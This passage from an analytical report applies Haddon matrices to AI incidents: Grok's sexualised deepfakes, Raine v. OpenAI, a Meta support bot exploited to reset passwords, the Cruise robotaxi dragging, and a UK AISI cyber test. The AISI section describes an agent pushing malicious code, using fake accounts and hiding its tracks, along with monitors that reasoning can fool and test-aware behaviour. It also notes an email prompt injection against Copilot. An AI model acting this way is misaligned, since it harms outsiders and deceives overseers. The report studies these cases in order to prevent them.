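The estimates of 1.8 and 3 million differ mostly because of definitions. Sampling error is small, since a random sample of 20,000 gives the 65% to within about one percentage point. The larger figure includes men and children. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the centre also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Its total could therefore include pictures like Musk's own.

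The centre's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain. It is based on 101 images in the sample, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, not counting mistakes in judging age. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed somebody who looked 18 or younger, about four times the centre's share, but it counted all such images, not just sexualised ones.

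X's design made this abuse unusually easy. The victim's photo was often already on the site, and the editing feature took one click. Grok's account then posted the result publicly, whereas someone using a separate "nudification" app, which turns ordinary photos into fake nudes, still has to decide to publish the picture. xAI had also given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, according to TechSpot.

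The matrix below covers the humiliation of the person shown, so the event is the image's publication. Brackets mark possible measures, and a dagger (†) marks an inferred entry.

| Phase | People | AI system | Technical surroundings | Rules and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Users ask for undressed pictures of other people (suspend their accounts) | Grok makes sexualised versions of real people's photos (refuse such edits) | One click starts an edit of a photo on X (let people block edits of their photos) | X's risk reports leave Grok out (assess each feature before launch) |
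| Event | Nobody asks the person shown† (require that person's agreement) | Grok's account posts the picture itself (deliver it privately) | X displays the picture before anyone checks it† (screen it first) | The feature stays open to everyone for about ten days (halt it when sexual output surges) |
| Post-event | The person shown has to find and report the picture (let regulators search) | The picture carries no mark that software can trace† (embed one) | Other accounts repost it† (block matching copies) | No EU law sets a deadline for removal (set one) |

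X called it misuse. In early January its safety account warned that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A spokesperson told reporters that X removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts. These measures address the users in the top left cell and the aftermath, but nothing in the event row, including the decision to let the chatbot publish.

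AI Forensics blamed weak guardrails (the limits on what Grok would produce). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that the guardrails "were not missing by accident" and that the company had removed them or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law required X to assess its service's risks every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

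However, guardrails are only one column of the matrix, and their effect depends on what they check. Suppose a user who means no harm asks Grok to put a friend on a beach, and the resulting picture is close to nudity. A filter that checks requests would miss this, but one that checks the finished picture could catch both this and most deliberate abuse. Private delivery would also help, since the user could delete the picture before anyone else saw it. A malicious user could still post the picture by hand, so private delivery would hinder deliberate abuse but not prevent it.

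On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said nobody could ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

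In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters had found Grok produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

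Regulators have been slower. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October it was starting to decide whether X had broken its legal duties. The European Commission's investigation was also still open on 3 December. Neither regulator has yet found that X broke the law over these images.

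### Takedown duties and the EU ban on nudification apps

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated images. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

This duty begins only after an image has been posted, and the platform then has 48 hours to remove it. At the rate Oh measured, Grok would have posted about 320,000 more sexualised images in that time. The Act also defines intimate images by nudity or sexual content, so it would not usually cover someone whom Grok had only shown in a bikini.

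Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, examined how well removal protects women in politics. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The 50 include eight members who appeared in images that were still online and another 22 whose names appeared on pages that combined their biography or portrait with a link to a nudification app.

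Shultz and colleagues criticised the EU's rules for acting after the harm, relying on victims to find the images, and placing the strictest duties on the largest platforms when most of these images are on small sites. The United Kingdom, like the United States, now requires removal of such images within 48 hours. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

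The EU ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, works earlier. It forms part of the AI Act and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent, in the wording that Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists three prohibited acts:

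- selling a system for the purpose of making such material
- selling a system without reasonable safety measures against it
- using a system to make it

The law therefore covers malicious developers, negligent developers and malicious users, and regulators don't have to choose a single culprit. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the prohibition on selling unsafe systems applies when such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. So a developer could break the law without wanting anyone to make fake nudes. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Kitson (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

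The ban might not cover many of the January images, because on a plain reading swimwear doesn't expose intimate parts. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle such questions. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too short to judge enforcement. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, had already argued that the problem on X went much further than Grok.

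Regulators therefore also need to reach the services that lead people to these tools. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Their complaint alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that over several months the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and drew him away from his family. The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used. They say OpenAI built it to foster emotional dependence and cut safety testing short to release it before a competitor's product.

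In October the parents changed their claim from recklessness to intentional misconduct, alleging that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm before Adam died. So even their classification of the conduct changed from unintended to intended harm as they gathered evidence.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It argued that if ChatGPT had contributed to the death, the cause was Adam's own misuse, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI added that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT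 as the company had programmed it to work.

OpenAI treats his evasion of the safeguards as a breach of its terms. His parents say he avoided warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and that the chatbot itself had suggested such a reason.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The post was about ChatGPT in general, so it does not establish whether this happened in Adam's conversations.

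Longer conversations would carry more risk even if ChatGPT's safeguards stayed equally reliable throughout. The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If ChatGPT had answered 99% of those messages safely, to use an invented figure, it would still have answered about four badly. OpenAI's claim of more than 100 referrals and the parents' claim of harmful replies can therefore both be true.

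The matrix below uses the death as the event. It gives the source of each claim, because no court had tested the claims when the two sides made them.

| Cell | Factor | Who says so | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event, people | Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years | OpenAI | Earlier treatment |
| Pre-event, AI system | Safeguards weaken in long conversations | OpenAI in general; the parents in his case | A separate program checks each reply |
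| Pre-event, technical surroundings | Software flagged his messages, but nobody stepped in | The parents | Serious flags reach a trained person |
| Pre-event, rules and organisations | OpenAI cut safety testing short | The parents | An outside body approves the release |
| Pre-event, rules and organisations | The terms required a parent's consent, but he could use ChatGPT without it | OpenAI for the rule; the parents for his use | Age checks and linked parental accounts |
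| Event, people | Nobody near him knew how immediate the danger was | Inferred | An alert to a parent or other trusted person |
| Post-event, rules and organisations | His parents discovered the conversations after his death | The parents | Companies report such deaths so that others can learn from them |

Restricting access to lethal means also belongs in the event row. The misuse defence focuses on Adam's conduct and the rules he was supposed to follow. In Haddon's terms, such rules are an active measure, and a very weak one, because they depend on the self-control of a teenager in crisis. The parents' case is also incomplete, because plaintiffs suing one company have little reason to dwell on health care or on what other people around a troubled teenager could do if they were warned.

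The court's decision may depend heavily on whether OpenAI could have foreseen how Adam used ChatGPT. Under California law, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have anticipated it. Less extreme fault by the user can only reduce the damages. OpenAI will find it hard to call conversations about self-harm unforeseeable, since it had written a rule against them and run software to detect them. It could still argue that the chatbot did not cause the death.

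OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents when its systems detect signs of acute distress. The next month it reported that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in its own tests of difficult long conversations. This result would be a large improvement if it carried over to real use, but a 5% failure rate could still produce many bad replies in conversations as long as Adam's.

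By the end of 2025 no court had ruled on what caused his death or on the misuse defence. The wider litigation has since grown. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same San Francisco court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

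### Meta's support assistant

Meta announced its AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026 as a way to "resolve account problems", according to *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). To do this, the assistant could start password resets, and the attackers exploited that ability.

Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy". It has powers that the person instructing it lacks, and it uses them without checking whose authority it is acting on. A human support worker can make the same mistake, but not nearly as often. If the takeovers ran from mid-April to the end of May, the 20,225 accounts in Meta's notice average more than 450 a day.

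Accounts differ on how long the abuse lasted. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) gives six weeks, which fits the start date in Meta's notice. Whittaker called the abuse "months-long", and Tangermann cites Telegram messages suggesting that the weakness had existed for several months. If the longer estimates are right, Meta may have missed some early cases.

The matrix covers the account holders' loss, and the event is the moment an attacker takes control.

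| Phase | People | AI system | Technical surroundings | Rules and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Thieves can sell stolen usernames (close the markets) | The assistant can start a password reset (remove that power) | The recovery system does not match the email address to the account (require a match) | Nobody tries enough hostile requests before launch† (make such tests compulsory) |
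| Event | The account holder has no second login check (turn it on by default) | Nothing limits how many resets the assistant starts† (a daily limit) | The new password works at once† (a delay, with a warning to the old address) | No alarm alerts staff to the surge† (monitor resets to new addresses) |
| Post-event | The account holder cannot log in (a quick way to report the theft) | Owners have to ask the same assistant for help† (offer human staff) | The thief's changes stay in place† (restore the earlier settings) | Meta writes to account holders weeks after the first takeovers (notify them sooner) |

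The news reports labelled the incident differently. Whittaker wrote that hackers had "tricked" the chatbot, which makes the attackers sound ingenious. Tangermann wrote that they got access "just by asking". Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, called it a bug.

Whittaker reports that the weakness affected accounts without two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. People who see the incident as hacking may therefore tell account holders to turn this on. That is sensible advice, but it is an active measure that millions of people will ignore, and it leaves the assistant's powers unchanged. People who see the incident as a bug have a better first repair, which is to match the email address. But they may think that repair is enough and never ask why a chatbot should be able to start a reset at all.

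Meta could let the assistant explain how recovery works and pass the request to a separate program that verifies ownership. An attacker could still mislead the assistant, but the separate program would not act on the conversation. This would also protect owners when the assistant misunderstands an honest request and selects the wrong account. However, some owners who have lost access to their old email address would wait longer, so Meta would still need staff to help them.

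AI systems can also expose data without an attacker. Tangermann mentions a report that in March an AI agent inside Meta caused a serious security incident by exposing sensitive user data to people who were not authorised to see it. The harm differed from the Instagram takeovers, but limiting what each system can access would be worth considering in both cases.

### Who chose which label

In the disputes over Grok and ChatGPT, each side used the label that suited its interests. X and OpenAI pointed to users who had broken their rules, while researchers and bereaved parents pointed to the products' design. Both sides may be sincere, but a company that accepted the word "failure", or parents who accepted the word "misuse", would weaken their own legal case.

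Meta is the exception, since it gave both explanations in its notice. Its position was different because the victims it had to notify had never spoken to the assistant, so it could not plausibly blame them, and because it needed to assure regulators that it had found and fixed a fault. Journalists had no such stake but still chose different labels for the same facts.

The companies' statements were a poor guide to what they did. X threatened users and then restricted the image generator. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents two months before it told a court that Adam's misuse was to blame. These product changes are more useful for finding preventive measures than the misuse or accident label, because the engineers had to decide what to change whether or not the company's lawyers admitted a fault.

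## Incidents with no outside attacker: a robotaxi injury and an AI agent test

X and OpenAI could point to users who had broken their rules. Cruise had no such user to blame when one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and neither did the British government testers whose AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project in July 2026. Both cases look like accidents, so they test whether a matrix can help find measures that looking for the fault would miss.

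### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. The blow threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car braked too late to lose much speed, hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour. The first driver fled, and rescuers had to free the woman from under the car.

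Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the second movement happened because the collision detection software had classified the impact as one from the side, so the car tried to get out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the crash for Cruise's own investigation. It found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view, but the software never classified or tracked them. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

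The table covers the woman's injuries, and the event is the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Cell | Factor | Basis | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event, people | A driver hit her and threw her into the next lane | Documented | Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars |
| Pre-event, rules and organisations | No permit required a test with a person lying beside or under the car | Inferred | Such a test before a company may remove the human driver |
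| Event, AI system | The car had lost little speed when it hit her | Documented | Slow down whenever a pedestrian is in the next lane |
| Post-event, people | Nobody could check under the car before it moved | Inferred | A remote operator has to approve any movement after a crash |
| Post-event, AI system | The software mistook the impact for one from the side | Documented | Stay still after any impact that might involve a person |
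| Post-event, technical surroundings | The first video clip that reached Cruise's staff ended before the car moved again | Documented | Send video until the car has stopped for good |
| Post-event, rules and organisations | Cruise's written crash reports left out the dragging | Documented | Regulators receive the full recording automatically |

Public accounts do not divide the woman's injuries between the two impacts and the dragging, so outsiders can't say how much of the damage came after the event. But the dragging was the easiest part to prevent, because the car only had to stay where it was. Preventing the first impact would have required changing the behaviour of a driver whom Cruise did not control. Whether the robotaxi could have avoided the second impact is disputed. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that it should have slowed earlier, because a pedestrian was already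 in the next lane, but once she landed in front of it there was hardly time to brake.

An analyst could also treat the dragging as a second event, since it transferred mechanical energy to the woman's body again. The classification error would then be a pre-event factor. Either choice works, but an analyst who asked only what caused the collision would blame the first driver and might leave out the dragging.

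### An incomplete account

Cruise's executives made roughly that mistake. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that they were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi instead of the driver who had fled. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise's representatives met city, state and federal officials on 3 October. The representatives played the full video but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them.

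| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Approved a penalty of $112,500 |
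| September 2024 | NHTSA | Imposed a penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | Agreed to defer prosecution over a false report, with a fine of $500,000 |
| December 2024 | GM | Stopped funding the robotaxi business |

The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small next to the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry passengers in its main market. Cruise halted driverless operations across the country two days later, its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. GM blamed the final closure on the time and money needed to expand the business and on growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

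Cruise's incomplete account to regulators could not worsen the woman's injuries, but it mattered for other pedestrians because robotaxis with the same software stayed on the road for another three weeks. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The account therefore belongs after the event in the woman's matrix, but before the event in the matrix of anyone the same fault might have injured later.

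Investigators also disagreed about intent. Quinn Emanuel found no deliberate deception, but Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Although a court or prosecutor has to resolve that disagreement, a regulator can get better information next time without doing so. It can require companies to send NHTSA the full recording automatically, which works whether a company is evasive or disorganised.

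### Adding layers to the matrix

The 2019 version of the Haddon matrix for automated vehicles combines the matrix with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents. In Reason's model, each protection is a slice of cheese, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. The combined version, which applies to cars that can drive themselves without a human ready to take over, keeps Haddon's three phases but replaces his columns with six layers. The driver becomes "human", the vehicle splits into software and hardware, and the physical environment splits into the communications network and the roads. The social environment stays the same. An analyst looks for a countermeasure in every layer and asks whether one layer could make up for a hole in another.

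It also calls for engineers to look for edge conditions, which are situations they did not design the car to handle. Engineers know some of these limits because they set them, for example by restricting a car to one district. Other limits come from assumptions that nobody has examined. Early airbags, for instance, killed children and short women in the front seat because their designers had assumed an upright passenger the size of an adult man.

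| Layer | In the Cruise crash |
|---|---|
| Human | One driver hit the woman and fled, and nobody in the robotaxi could stop it |
| Software | It misread the impact, lost track of her and chose to pull over |
| Hardware | The brakes worked, and a camera had her legs in view |
| Communications network | The first clip to reach staff did not include the dragging |
| Roads | Nothing at the roadside could tell the car that someone was underneath† |
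| Social environment | The law required crash reports, but Cruise's were incomplete |

† Inferred.

In an ordinary matrix, the entry "the car failed to detect her" might lead an engineer to propose another sensor. The layered version separates software from hardware, which shows that the camera had captured what the car needed but the software had not used it. A software update could therefore fix the problem, and Cruise's recall was such an update.

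The system also lacked redundancy. The software that had lost track of the woman also determined what the car did next, and no other layer could stop it. A remote operator or a separate sensor under the car could have provided an independent check.

The Swiss cheese image also fits less well because pulling over was itself a safety measure, intended to keep a damaged car from blocking traffic. It did harm because the car did it in the wrong circumstances, which is closer to the airbag example than to a hole in a slice. To find such a problem in advance, engineers have to ask when each protection could injure someone. Filling in the post-event row is an obvious time to ask, since it requires an entry for what the car does after hitting a person. It is harder to know whether engineers would have thought, before October 2023, of someone lying under the car, and hindsight makes this look easier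 than it was.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, measures what advanced AI models can do, including how well they could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 its staff were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. They ran seven models 122 times in all. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

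AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unsanctioned behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed it in one run in 35, about 3%.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people, or told it to leave outsiders alone.

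In August, UK AISI wrote that its investigation had found no evidence of real-world harm. By October, it stated outright in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that "no real-world harm was caused". Some of the actions had limited effects outside the test, and a real person had to deal with the fake accounts. Still, the incident was essentially a near miss, and planners can use the same matrix to learn from near misses.

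The matrix below covers the outsiders the agent targeted. The event runs from the agent's first contact with them until staff stopped the tests. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's users would have needed a separate matrix. As before, measures are in brackets and † marks an inferred entry.

| Phase | People | AI system | Technical surroundings | Rules and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
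| Pre-event | Staff set up some tasks so that they seemed impossible within the rules (try each task first) | The developer's filters against dangerous cyber activity are off (turn them off only in a sealed network) | The agent can reach the open internet (allow only the sites it needs) | Staff have not reassessed internet access as models improve (justify it for each test) |
| Event | The project relies on its maintainer to recognise malicious code (a second reviewer) | The agent covers its tracks when challenged (train it to stop and report) | No monitor built for the test watches the runs live (one that can block actions) | Nobody has to approve actions that affect outsiders† (require approval) |
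| Post-event | Outsiders don't know that an AI agent contacted them† (tell them promptly) | Later agents reuse what earlier ones left online (end all runs after the first alert) | Fake accounts and files remain online (remove them with the platform's help) | No plan sets out whom to notify† (write one before the test) |

AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 30 July the company reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic had told Claude in those tests that it was in a simulation without internet access. Blocking every site not on an approved list would have limited the damage in both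 situations, whether staff had opened the connection deliberately or by mistake.

The disabled filters are harder to replace because AISI turns them off to measure the most a model can do, and a test with the filters on would not measure that. The technical surroundings therefore have to provide the protection that the AI system lacks during the test.

Monitoring failed mainly because it was slow. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag unusual data leaving a test machine until the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. As at Arup, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem, so a faster shutdown would have achieved little without an earlier alert.

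AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. By then it had notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and the two had worked together to remove what the agent left behind and tell the users the agent had contacted. This notice lets users check whether they ran any of the agent's code. It came too late to help the maintainer decide whether to trust the fake accounts, so the maintainer's caution mattered a great deal. AISI acknowledged that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance.

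### Replaying the attack

AISI could not at first tell whether Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a real person or as a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. During long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary, from which the agent continues. The AISI team took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added statements that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with responses produced by a simulator that had no internet connection. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

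After about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 statements it continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added a section prohibiting the attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the direct prohibition worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred that the attack was wrong.

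All the models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 (six of seven) frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models.

The models' written reasoning partly explains the attacks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it found a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer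 was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably serves to get the task done, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training that could confirm this.

They then built 100 other simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
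| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of an obstacle, so it might attack if the obstacle were easier to pass. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, since in 89% of runs its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated.

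Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from models behaving well when they suspected a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Until someone settles that disagreement, a low score in a simulation is weak evidence that an agent would be safe with an open internet connection.

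### What investigators need from the logs

AISI could run these experiments because it had the agents' complete records. Most outside investigators have much less. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records an investigator needs and how to sort what they reveal. Their framework has three groups of causes:

- System factors are fixed parts of the agent, such as its training data, the way developers trained it, its standing instructions and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools).
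- Contextual factors belong to the particular use. They include the task, the tools available and the information the agent encounters.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a suitable action or to carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

System and contextual factors make errors more likely. In the AISI case, Mythos 5's training is a system factor, while the open internet connection and the seemingly impossible tasks are contextual factors. Treating a real maintainer as simulated was an error of understanding. Attacking when the model could identify the harm looks more like an error of decision-making.

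Investigators need three kinds of record to tell such errors apart. Activity logs contain the agent's instructions, everything it read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and what the developer had recently changed. Tool records list what each tool allowed the agent to do and the tool's state at the time. Some of this is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that ordinary incident reports contain edited logs and that companies keep the full versions for investigators who ask.

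Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but it is unclear from the public notices whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. These two errors need different fixes, and nobody outside Microsoft can check whether the company chose the right one without the logs.

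The framework helps someone filling in a Haddon matrix by dividing the AI system column into parts that different engineers can change, much as the six-layer model separates a car's software from its hardware. It also helps turn inferred entries into documented ones. However, it offers little help with the post-event row because it has no phases. For example, an investigator who used it alone could explain why Mythos 5 wrote to the maintainer without asking who told the maintainer afterwards.

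Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its output. The replays also suggest that a monitor relying on an agent's reasoning may judge an attack harmless if that reasoning wrongly describes the target as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents for this reason. A monitor should therefore check what the agent is doing and to whom, whatever explanation the agent gives.

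### A component or an attacker?

Anthropic's public statements placed the problem in different columns at different times. In August, the company emphasized the test, saying that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, it shifted the emphasis to the model, examining Mythos 5's conduct to learn about its alignment.

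By the usual definitions the AISI case is an accident, because no person intended harm. But the maintainer could not have distinguished it from an attack by a human with several fake accounts, and the same caution was the right defence against both. It is also an unusual accident because Mythos 5, unlike a worn brake pad, could often identify the danger it was creating when someone asked.

The best reason to treat such an agent as an attacker is that it adapts. AISI found that Mythos 5 kept searching for new routes when others failed, and that it considered adopting a new identity after the challenge to its code. A measure that closes one route may therefore send the agent to another. In the invented example of wrongful payments, the company had to estimate this displacement for fraud but not for errors. With an agent, it has to be estimated even though nobody means any harm.

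In other respects an agent is very different from a criminal. Its developer can retrain it, read its reasoning and replay the same moment many times with one detail changed. A plain instruction stopped it in 22 of 25 samples, while a bank could not expect a notice to deter thieves that often. Its answers also don't prove that it weighed the harm and went ahead anyway, because many of the attacking runs contained no reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to answer questions about harm correctly without having the same effect on its behaviour in long, difficult tasks. If so, developers can work on the defect.

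The agent therefore belongs in the AI system column, where someone can change it. But planners should test the measures in the other three columns as they would against a human attacker. Instructing the agent to leave outsiders alone takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but the network limits still have to hold when the agent ignores that instruction. The staff who set those limits should assume that the agent will look for a way around them.

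Calling the agent an attacker could also make the people who connected it to the internet look like its victims, a drawback similar to the one Krueger saw in the word "accident". AISI avoided this by listing its own decisions among the causes, including the open connection, the faulty task instructions and the lack of live monitoring.

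## Which intervention points the incidents share, and which they do not

The case against sorting AI harms by intent before looking for ways to prevent them rests on four claims:

1. Researchers, companies and officials sort AI harms by whether somebody meant to cause them.
2. People who have chosen a label concentrate on some actors and measures and overlook others.
3. Deliberate and unintended harms have causes in common.
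4. Acting on those causes reduces both kinds of harm.

If labels had no effect on anyone's thinking, incidents could still share causes and remedies, but planners would find those remedies anyway, and sorting by intent would do no damage.

### Does intent decide the label?

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. An AI model read the reports on each incident and assigned it to one of the 24 types of risk in Slattery and colleagues' repository. The model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

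When an incident could fit more than one type, the model had to classify it first by whether a person or the system had caused it. Incidents in which a person deliberately used AI to do harm went under malicious actors and misuse, while those in which the system failed by itself went under misinformation or system failures. In all, 3,828 incidents, or 43%, were classified under malicious actors and misuse.

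Thieves were behind the Instagram takeovers, but the coding scheme counts the incident as a security vulnerability rather than misuse because it has a separate category for attacks on an AI system itself. Brundage and colleagues included such attacks in malicious use, so they would have counted it as misuse. The 43% therefore depends on the coding scheme as well as on what people intended.

### Do labels hide actors and measures?

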